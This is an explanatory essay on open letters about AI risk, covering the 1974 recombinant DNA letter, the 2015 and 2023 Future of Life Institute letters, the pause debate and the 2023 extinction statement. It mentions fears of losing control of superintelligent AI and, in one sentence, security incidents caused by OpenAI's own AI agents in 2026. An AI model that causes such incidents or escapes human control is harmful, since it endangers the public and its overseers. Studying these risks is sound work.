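# Open letters to AI leaders about AI risk: what they achieved and where they fell short

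## How an open letter can work and how to judge its effect

An open letter is a published appeal with named signatories, addressed to someone with power but meant for everyone to read. Academics have written them about subjects from nuclear weapons to internet law. Since 2015, researchers, employees of AI companies and public figures have used them to press companies and governments to take the risks of AI seriously. Those risks range from machine-written propaganda and lost jobs to the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Signatories have asked for measures from more safety research to a halt in building the most capable systems.

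The addressee of an open letter is the person, company or government that the signatories want to act. In most letters, the signatories make a demand for a specific action as well as voicing a concern such as "AI could endanger the public". The signatories of a well-known letter of 2023, for example, made the demand "Stop training more powerful models for six months". Anyone can check later whether the addressee met a demand like this.

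The main difference between a petition and an open letter is that a petition relies on the number of people who sign, whoever they are, while an open letter relies on its signatories' standing or knowledge of the subject. A private letter reaches only its addressee, who can ignore it without facing public criticism. A company's own statement is a position or a promise rather than an appeal, because the company is the party that would have to act. These categories sometimes overlap. In the summer of 1973, for instance, biologists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to write to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences about the hazards of splicing DNA, and turned this letter between colleagues into an open one by also agreeing to publish it.

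### Routes of influence

The most direct way an open letter can work is through press coverage. Journalists find it hard to report worry about a technology when nothing has happened yet, but a letter signed by well-known people is an event they can cover. The coverage then gives officials and company managers a reason to respond. This attention can fade within weeks if nobody takes up the letter's demand.

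Officials can also use the text itself. A civil servant or legislator who already leans towards acting needs to justify it in writing, and can cite a warning signed by recognised experts. This works best when the demand names an office and a task, because the official can then adopt the wording almost unchanged.

An open letter can also work by showing people who privately share a worry that many others share it. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 engineers think a product launch is reckless, but each guesses that only four or five colleagues agree. Nobody speaks, because a lone objector risks her standing. Then 30 of them sign a public letter. The letter may not change anyone's opinion of the launch, but everyone now knows that many colleagues think it reckless, and knows that the others know this too. This common knowledge makes objecting less risky. A letter with few signatures can have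 the opposite effect, because waverers will infer that few people are willing to speak.

Reputation matters most for a company that has publicly claimed to act responsibly. If respected scientists dispute that claim in an open letter, the company may lose customers, recruits or the goodwill of regulators. It has little reason to worry if the letter wouldn't change how any of those groups behave.

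Leverage is what signatories can withhold or impose if the addressee refuses the demand, such as their labour, their votes or legal action. Employees have more concrete leverage than a professor outside the company, who has no labour to withdraw from it. When engineers sign a letter to their own management, they show how many of them might leave, and a company that depends on scarce skills has to take that seriously. Experiments on public persuasion can measure whether letters also change the minds of the wider public.

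### Why a company may agree and still not act

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, compete with one another. This is a problem for anyone who asks one of them to pause, that is, to stop training or releasing more capable models for a set time or until certain conditions hold. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Two companies share a market worth 10 points. If both pause, or both continue, each takes 5. If only one continues, it takes 8 and its rival takes 2. But every company that continues also creates a danger, which costs each of the two companies 2 points. Subtracting the cost of the danger from each company's share of the market gives these results:

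| | Company B pauses | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company A pauses | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 0, B: 6 |
| Company A continues | A: 6, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

Company A's managers do not know what B will do, so they consider both cases. If B pauses, A gets 6 points by continuing and 5 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better by one point either way, because it gains A 3 points from the market and loses only 2 points to danger. B's managers reason the same way, so both companies continue and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 5 points each would get from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The managers of both companies could agree with every sentence of an open letter about the danger and still choose to continue.

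A letter can change the outcome only by changing the payoffs or the rules. It might convince managers that the danger they create takes more than 3 points from their own company, which would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. Staff departures or public anger might have the same effect. A penalty of 2 points for continuing lowers A's payoffs in the bottom row from 6 and 1 to 4 and −1, making pausing better in both columns. The penalty has to apply even when the rival continues too. If customers punish only a company that continues alone, that company gets 4, while two continuing companies still get 1 each. A joint pause would then hold once it existed, but neither company would want to begin it. Common knowledge could help in this case, since each company mainly needs confidence that the other will stop. A government can also remove the choice by binding both companies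 at once.

The problem is less severe if the companies face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they face it every quarter, and each will resume training for good if it catches the other breaking a joint pause. The company that breaks the pause gains one point once, then loses four points in every later quarter. A pause can then survive, but only if each company can see what the other is training and a one-quarter lead does not decide the whole contest, neither of which is safe to assume in AI.

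### Levels of effect and tests of attribution

The effect of an open letter can be judged at four levels. A letter that got wide newspaper coverage, for example, may have changed nothing inside the company it addressed.

| Level | What happens | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The press covers the letter | News reports, interviews with signatories |
| Agenda | Officials take up the matter | Hearings, committees, inquiries |
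| Commitment | The addressee promises something | A public pledge, including a voluntary commitment, which no law enforces |
| Conduct | Behaviour or law changes | Work that stops, money that moves, rules in force |

Something other than the letter may have caused a change at any of these levels. Four tests help determine whether to attribute the change to the letter, though none is decisive alone.

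Timing is the easiest evidence to check. The change has to come after the letter, and soon enough for a connection to be plausible. But people tend to write open letters when concern is already rising, and that rising concern may have caused both the letter and the change. It is better evidence if decision-makers cite the letter when they explain what they did, though officials sometimes quote experts to support a decision they had already made.

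Judging a letter's effect also requires looking for other causes, such as an accident, a lawsuit, an election, a competitor's product, or plans that existed before anyone signed. This helps in estimating how much of the change would probably have happened anyway. Finally, it matters whether the change lasted, though this bears more on the size of the effect than on its cause. A company that drops a promise once press coverage fades has probably changed little besides its publicity.

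### The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA

A letter from biology shows how the levels and tests apply. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing an experiment to put genetic material from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, and by the autumn Berg decided to postpone that step. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, when it later issued rules for this work, recounts the events in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

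New enzymes soon made splicing DNA much easier. After the conference letter of 1973, the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee. He met six colleagues at MIT on 17 April 1974, where one of them, Norton Zinder, argued that people with any courage would tell others not to do the experiments. The group presented its letter, signed by eleven people, at a press conference on 18 July.

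Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) made four requests in their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Most importantly, they asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories also asked colleagues to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacterial carriers. They asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks.

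The letter got wide press coverage, and some readers resented it. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained in the journal *Nature* about its pompous tone. The version printed there had left out a word, which made it look like a ban on his own long-standing research. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, by contrast, pledged to stop the experiments of the first type that he already had under way and not to start any of the second. He made the pledge in a 16-page memorandum and circulated hundreds of copies within about a month. This is unusually direct evidence that the letter changed what a scientist did, since Curtiss stopped work in progress and named the letter as his reason.

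The evidence that scientists observed the halt as a whole is less direct. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that they did so universally. Both accounts are retrospective, and Berg had led the group that asked for the halt, so "universally" deserves some caution. Still, enough biologists who disliked the request complied that the next dispute was about when to resume.

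Officials moved quickly. NIH had its advisory committee by October 1974, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) describes it as a response to the Academy panel's recommendations. In Britain, the Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how British science should react. About 150 people attended the international meeting from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On the last morning they backed a motion that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". They then approved a provisional statement on safety, with four or five people voting against it. Two of the opponents, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the letter that started the process. The next day, by Fredrickson's account, the NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

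NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. When it announced the guidelines, NIH (1976) traced them to the scientists' 1974 call for a halt, an international meeting and an advisory committee.

The case for crediting the letter with these changes is strong. The committee followed the letter within three months, the conference within eight and the guidelines within two years. The agency responsible also cited the scientists' call. The rules lasted, too. Fredrickson dates the first substantive relaxation to the end of 1978, and the advisory committee was still meeting in 1990.

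It is harder to rule out rival explanations for what followed the 1974 letter. Concern was already building before July 1974. Berg had postponed his experiment in 1971, organised a first meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, and received his task because of the conference letter that summer. Some form of guidance might have emerged without the 1974 letter. Fear of outside control also played a part. On the third evening at Asilomar, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and government regulation that scientists could face, and the audience became more determined to reach an agreement by the next day. That fear helps to explain the agreement, but it does not explain why laboratories had stopped work seven months earlier, and the letter remains the best explanation for that halt.

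Several features made compliance easier than it would be in a competitive industry. The field was small, with Berg and colleagues writing of "several groups" that planned such experiments. The signatories included people who were doing the work, such as Boyer and Cohen, and they bound themselves first. A rival laboratory could therefore see that some of those best placed to overtake it had stopped. Once there were rules, public funding gave laboratories another reason to comply. According to the National Library of Medicine, NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study that compares the episode with early work on AI safety, adds that NIH made the guidelines a condition of funding and that others followed them voluntarily. In the payoff table's terms, a laboratory that continued alone stood to lose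 its grant, which was worth more than a head start.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes in the field at the time, and Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that company representatives attended the conference. But commercial returns were still years away. Berg recalls that useful products took longer than scientists had expected, and he dates their steady growth to the mid-1980s. The months-long halt in 1974 set back scientists' work and their claims to priority more than it reduced anyone's revenue.

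Berg himself doubted that the method would transfer. Writing about stem cells and genetically modified crops, he argued that economic self-interest and conflicts over values often complicate newer disputes, whereas in 1975 scientists had settled the matter before permanent opposition could form. Even so, the argument continued for about five years in town meetings, court cases and draft laws, though Congress never passed a law restricting the research.

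The Asilomar participants also received an open letter that failed. Science for the People, an activist group whose signatories included molecular biologists, asked them to extend the halt until the public had a say in the rules. The participants did not formally discuss the letter and voted the next day to resume work. Its demand conflicted with what most of them wanted, and its signatories had no control over the participants' grants.

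None of this settles whether the 1974 warning was correct. Berg later judged that those who had seen no risk were right, because scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Whether a letter changes conduct is a separate question from whether it is right about the danger.

### The 2015 letter on AI research priorities

The first widely noticed open letter on AI risk asked for much less. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced AI. The MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded it in March 2014. The institute makes research grants, runs conferences and lobbies in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations. It has organised several of the best-known letters on AI, including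 the 2023 request for a six-month pause.

In the first days of 2015, the institute circulated a four-paragraph letter at a conference in Puerto Rico, and it published the letter on 12 January. The more than 150 original signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked AI researchers in general to work on making AI systems reliable, secure and subject to human control. A twelve-page document set out the research questions. Tegmark wanted the letter to unite people who feared superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks) with people who thought the press exaggerated such fears.

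That same year, Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme, and in the first round it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. This counts as an effect on conduct, since researchers did the kind of work the signatories had requested. The case for crediting the letter is weaker than the timing suggests, because Musk was a signatory and a member of the institute's scientific advisory board as well as the donor, and he might have paid for the programme anyway. The signatories' request also did not require any company to lose ground to a competitor, so the problem in the payoff table did not arise.

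## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for a six-month pause, which would have been a major sacrifice for them. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and its competitors had hurried to launch similar products. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which many people then considered the most capable model. The institute's letter was dated 22 March and became public on 28 March.

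### The demand and its design

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". The pause was to be public, verifiable by outsiders and include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It did not ask anyone to withdraw an existing product or to stop AI research in general.

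The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would meanwhile help policymakers to set up regulators dedicated to AI, track the most capable systems and large stocks of computing power, label machine-made text and images, certify products, decide who is liable for harm and fund safety research. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its answers to critics dated 31 March, the institute conceded that the work would take longer than six months and presented the pause as a way to channel political will.

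The signatories also quoted OpenAI's own statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. They said that point had come. OpenAI would look inconsistent if it carried on, although its wording was vague enough that it could disagree about the date.

Asking every developer to stop at once, with governments as a fallback, was a sensible response to the prisoner's dilemma. The institute believed that the companies would like to pause but felt pressure from competitors, and that a public promise by all of them would relieve that pressure. But the signatories offered no way for companies to check on one another, and they could not punish a company that refused. They also left the threshold vague. The institute later suggested using training computation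 as a proxy for a model's power, but gave no figure. OpenAI had not published the amount for GPT-4, so a rival could not have known exactly which of its own plans the signatories wanted it to pause.

The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. However, several signatories of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA that preceded it were giving up experiments of their own, while hardly any of the 2023 signatories could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4.

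### Who signed and who did not

The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with the heads of several non-profits and with AI experts. The experts included Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2015 letter, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Everyone else first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign it. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The institute counted 27,565 on 5 May, and the total later passed 30,000.

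The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed. The institute's list of prominent names includes three people at DeepMind, by then part of Google. But no one from OpenAI had signed by 30 March, according to Fortune, and neither had the chief executives of the companies best placed to train a more powerful model. The signatories were prominent but had very little leverage over those companies. The DeepMind employees could have refused to work, but the letter included no such threat.

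Some of the early signatures were fake. The institute had shared the letter under embargo, but somebody posted it on social media before the institute was ready to check signatures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, then appeared near the top of the list. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, told Brandon Gorrell, a writer at the media company Pirate Wires, that the institute had removed both fake signatures and tightened its checks. Altman's name still appeared again, along with the rapper Ja Rule's.

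Other entries named the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. The institute stopped displaying new signatures until its staff had caught up on verifying them, and said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list.

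The most important names were real. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, vouched for Bengio and Harari. Even so, people working in AI told Gorrell they did not trust the list at all. This distrust was a serious weakness, because a letter cannot create common knowledge of a shared worry if readers suspect the names are invented.

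### What the signatories expected

A small interview study shows that many genuine signatories had reservations too. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined why people had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly all the early signatories with a link to MIT, assuming that a message from an MIT address would reach them. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through an online form. Interviewees saw and approved how the study represented them.

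Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Most also did not share the fear of catastrophe in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. These people signed because they wanted companies to slow down, regulators to act or the public to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

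The study acknowledges most of its limits. It was written for a university course and was not peer-reviewed. It describes its sample as exceptionally small and biased, because it drew on signatories and so included little from people who rejected the letter. About three-quarters of the people emailed did not contribute, and heavy recruitment at one university may have skewed the answers further. The study cannot establish what share of all signatories expected a pause, but it does show that a signature was poor evidence of belief in the whole text, even among people the institute had approached first.

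At a technology conference in Paris in June 2023, Musk likewise said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and explained that he had wanted to put his view on record, Fortune reported. A request that signatories expect to fail can still draw attention to lesser measures, but it puts less pressure on companies, because they have little reason to fear what signatories will do after a refusal the signatories expected.

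### Criticisms and replies

The sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. The letter's first footnote listed *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. DAIR (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for machine-made media, but objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" directed readers to imaginary dangers and away from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data to build products, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

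Their second objection was that describing software as a mind that might escape control makes it seem like a responsible agent, when the people who build and sell it are accountable. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and that hold them liable for what their products generate. They also argued that the race to build ever larger models was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". Companies chose to build these models for profit, in their view, and regulation could change those choices.

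Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about untruth, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter after he bought it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a cited researcher who stood by the letter. He thought it sensible to prepare for unlikely events with devastating consequences.

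Tegmark replied that short-term and long-term risks both deserved serious attention, and that citing a paper to support one sentence did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. The institute added that it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers, and had supported laws against such harms, including the EU's AI Act.

The DAIR statement went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because the signatories had asked about propaganda and lost jobs and had called for liability. Yet they had written nothing about the treatment of workers or the taking of data, and the letter's most memorable passages concerned the loss of control over civilisation. In the interviews, many signatories worried most about misinformation, unemployment and concentrated power, and some about badly paid data workers. These worries were close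 to the critics' own. The critics were therefore wrong if they took each signature as support for the institute's philosophy, but they had reason to say that the letter's text drew attention away from other concerns.

The disagreement continued after the letter. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the "distraction argument" that focusing on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. It also treats broad support for the 2023 moratorium as evidence that the two camps share an objection to unrestrained AI development. Much of the disagreement depends on whether concern for one danger reduces concern for the other, which researchers later tested experimentally.

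Other critics suspected a commercial motive. The essay *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* points out that a threshold at GPT-4 would stop OpenAI from improving its best model while its competitors, some of which employed signatories, could keep improving theirs up to that level. Tegmark called it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow the competition. He told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that the letter was not about one company. Asked about foreign competitors, the institute also argued that six months was too short for others to catch up. Even if that is true, competitors would still have narrowed the gap. The signatories could have avoided the problem by asking each laboratory not to exceed its own best model.

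Musk's position made this suspicion more credible. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018 on bad terms. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023), his foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other donor it listed. On 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, he had incorporated an AI company in Nevada. In April he spoke on television of building a rival to ChatGPT, and in July he presented the company as xAI. This doesn't prove that he signed in bad faith, since someone in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely prefer that everybody stops and still build when nobody does. But it was hard for other companies to believe he would accept the restraint he was asking of them.

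Altman responded to the letter on 13 April, speaking by video to an audience at MIT. He agreed with its call for caution and greater rigour about safety, but did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it" (Fox News, 2023). His main complaint was that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Mitchell, who disagreed with him about much else, had also said that the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear. Both were right about this, and the institute's suggestion about computation only partly answered them. Altman added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the signatories had left out. A limit on training would still have allowed a company to give an existing model access to the internet or other software.

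Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, refused to sign for the opposite reason. In an essay for *Time*, he argued that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He thought a sufficiently intelligent system whose goals differ from ours could kill everyone, and that learning to prevent this might take decades, so he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt. The Future of Life Institute had presented the six months as a minimum and a beginning, but the letter did not specify what should happen if the safety protocols were unfinished by then. The programmer James Koppel, whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, held a view close to Yudkowsky's but signed anyway, because he would do a lot to convince even one person to take the danger more seriously.

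### The effect on public debate and on governments

The letter clearly succeeded in getting attention. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world covered it within days, and disputes over its text, its donors and its fake signatures kept it in the news. Six months later, Tegmark told the *Guardian* that people had been afraid to voice their worries about AI in case they looked like scaremongers, and that the letter had made such talk acceptable. He was describing the common-knowledge route, though he had an interest in the letter's success. The interviews partly support his account, since several signatories valued the letter mainly as a public statement that many respected people could join.

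The demand was popular in opinion polls. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated from a survey that spring that about half of American adults supported a pause on some AI research and about a quarter opposed it. This suggests that politicians could have supported a pause without offending most voters. But few people vote on such a question, so broad approval gave the signatories little leverage. The survey also does not show whether the letter changed anyone's mind, because there is no matching result from before its publication.

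Twelve members of the European Parliament gave the clearest official response in an open letter published on 17 April 2023. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the EU's draft AI Act. They agreed with the central message of the institute's letter, that powerful AI needed significant political attention, but found some of its statements alarmist. They promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI within the act and asked the US president and the president of the European Commission to convene an international summit, but did not endorse the pause.

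The letter probably prompted this reply, which came within three weeks and cited it. It is much less certain that the letter changed the law. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the governments of the member states had already added general-purpose AI to their version in December 2022. Legislators had also seen from ChatGPT why such systems mattered. The final act, which entered into force in August 2024, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. They must test these models and report serious incidents, but they may still train larger ones. The Parliament would probably have written some rules of this kind without the letter. The letter's most plausible effect was to help the members who already wanted them.

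A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. Altman testified, as did Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who had signed the letter. When senators asked about the pause, Altman said that the letter framed the problem wrongly and that safety standards and audits mattered more than a fixed number of months. He proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. The signatories had got their demand discussed in Congress, but senators had ample reason to question Altman anyway, since his company had made the most talked-about product of the year. Congress did not enact a moratorium.

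Other official reactions are harder to trace to the letter. The institute reported that UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to urge governments to apply the agency's principles on AI ethics faster. In the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. The group's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, so the complaint and his signature probably both came from a concern that predated the letter. Italy's privacy regulator also took action against OpenAI that spring, but it acted under data protection law and over personal data, so the letter should not be credited with that case.

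In Britain, the investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed the letter, became chair of the government's new taskforce on advanced AI in June 2023, and in November the government held an international summit on AI safety. Hogarth's appointment put a signatory in a position to act, but this does not show that the government appointed him or called the summit because of the letter. Overall, the letter influenced the policy agenda by giving officials a text to cite and a demand to argue about when ChatGPT had already drawn their attention to AI.

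### The effect on companies

No laboratory announced the pause. In a podcast interview on 31 March, the hosts asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied, according to Fortune, and he saw no effective way to do it without governments. Tegmark later reported that many company leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause but could not stop alone. Leaders could say this in private without consequence, and outsiders cannot check their remarks, but the remarks fit the payoff table from the first section.

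Altman's remarks to the MIT audience about GPT-5, the planned successor to GPT-4, could look like compliance. An early version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time", he said. At the Senate hearing in May he said that OpenAI had no plans to begin within six months, and in June he told an event in India that the company was "nowhere close", as recorded in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If Altman's statements were accurate, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 during the six months that the signatories had asked for, which ended in September.

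Altman did not say that the letter was why OpenAI had not started training GPT-5. He made the remark in April to correct a factual mistake, and he gave other explanations for the delay. In June he said that OpenAI still needed new ideas and safety audits for GPT-5. At the MIT event he had also predicted the end of the era of "giant, giant models" and said his company would improve them in other ways, as Musto (2023) reported for Fox News. The lull had also begun before the letter. By Altman's account, OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 between the end of its training and its release, so by April 2023 it had gone well over half a year without starting on a successor. No one outside the company could verify his statements, and a February analysis by Morgan Stanley, based on sales of graphics chips, had claimed that training was already under way.

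Reiner believed that companies had slowed down somewhat, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have moved otherwise. Google's conduct suggests otherwise. In May 2023, two months into the proposed pause, the company announced that it was training a model called Gemini. It presented the model in December and claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it had used. By its own account, Google was training a more powerful system than GPT-4 during the months when the signatories had asked everyone to stop.

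In July 2023 seven American developers, including OpenAI and Google, gave the White House voluntary commitments to have outsiders test their models and to develop watermarks. Both measures resemble ones the letter's signatories had called for, but the administration had negotiated them with the companies, neither side gave the letter as the reason, and similar proposals had circulated for years. None of the seven promised to pause, so the letter failed to secure a commitment to its central demand. Altman did sign a statement in May on the risk of extinction, but it did not ask for a halt, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

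The letter also failed to change what companies did. By June 2025 the research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained at the scale of GPT-4 or above, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Most of the models Epoch counted came after the proposed six months had passed, but the signatories had wanted such training to resume only under shared, independently audited safety protocols, and the companies went ahead without them.

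On the letter's first anniversary, in March 2024, Aguirre, one of its organisers, wrote that instead of pausing, companies had made vast investments in the infrastructure for training ever larger systems. OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026, but in response to security incidents caused by its own AI agents.

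## The short statements on extinction risk, 2023, and superintelligence, 2025

The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the pause letter, but two months later several of them signed a warning about human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks, published the warning on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

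In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another one-sentence statement, 30 words long, whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Both groups of organisers wrote that they hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures shared a view. Because the two statements are so similar in form, comparing them shows unusually clearly how a demand affects who will sign.

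### A warning without a demand

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of using one sentence instead of a longer letter. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that the brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, as HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports. The pause letter had run into this problem, since some of its signatories disliked most of its text. Someone could sign the new statement while favouring a halt to training, a licensing system, more research or no new law.

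The Center for AI Safety wrote in the note introducing its *Statement on AI Risk* that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to remove this obstacle. It seems to have succeeded with company leaders. According to HOLO, the statement was a "coming-out" for some who had voiced their worries only in private.

More than 350 people had signed by the time of publication, including over 100 professors of AI. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed. So did some of their senior colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati at OpenAI, Shane Legg at Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI. The scientists included Yoshua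 Bengio, Stuart Russell, several professors at Chinese universities and Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had just left Google to speak more openly.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. It also states that the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which avoided the embarrassment over fake names that had damaged the pause letter.

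DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that the 2023 statement did not specify what the dangers were, how anyone might reduce them or who should do so. The signatories addressed nobody in particular, and nobody can check whether something has become "a global priority", whereas anyone could check whether OpenAI had stopped training for six months. Altman could sign the statement and continue the same work without contradicting himself. Signing also did not put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals, so the prisoner's dilemma that had defeated the pause letter did not arise.

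### Uptake in Britain and the European Union

Officials took up the statement quickly, especially in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He also pointed out that he had met the heads of the major AI companies the week before, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, so some of the government's engagement with AI companies came before the statement.

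| Date | What the UK government did |
|---|---|
| March | Published a white paper on AI that dealt with existential risk in four words: "high impact, low probability" |
| April | Announced a taskforce on AI with £100 million |
| 18 May | Sunak told reporters travelling to a summit of the G7 countries that AI needed "guardrails" |
| 24 May | Sunak discussed "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
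| 30 May | *The Center for AI Safety published its statement* |
| 7 June | Announced an international summit on AI safety |
| 26 October | Sunak quoted the statement and announced an AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Hosted the summit at Bletchley Park |

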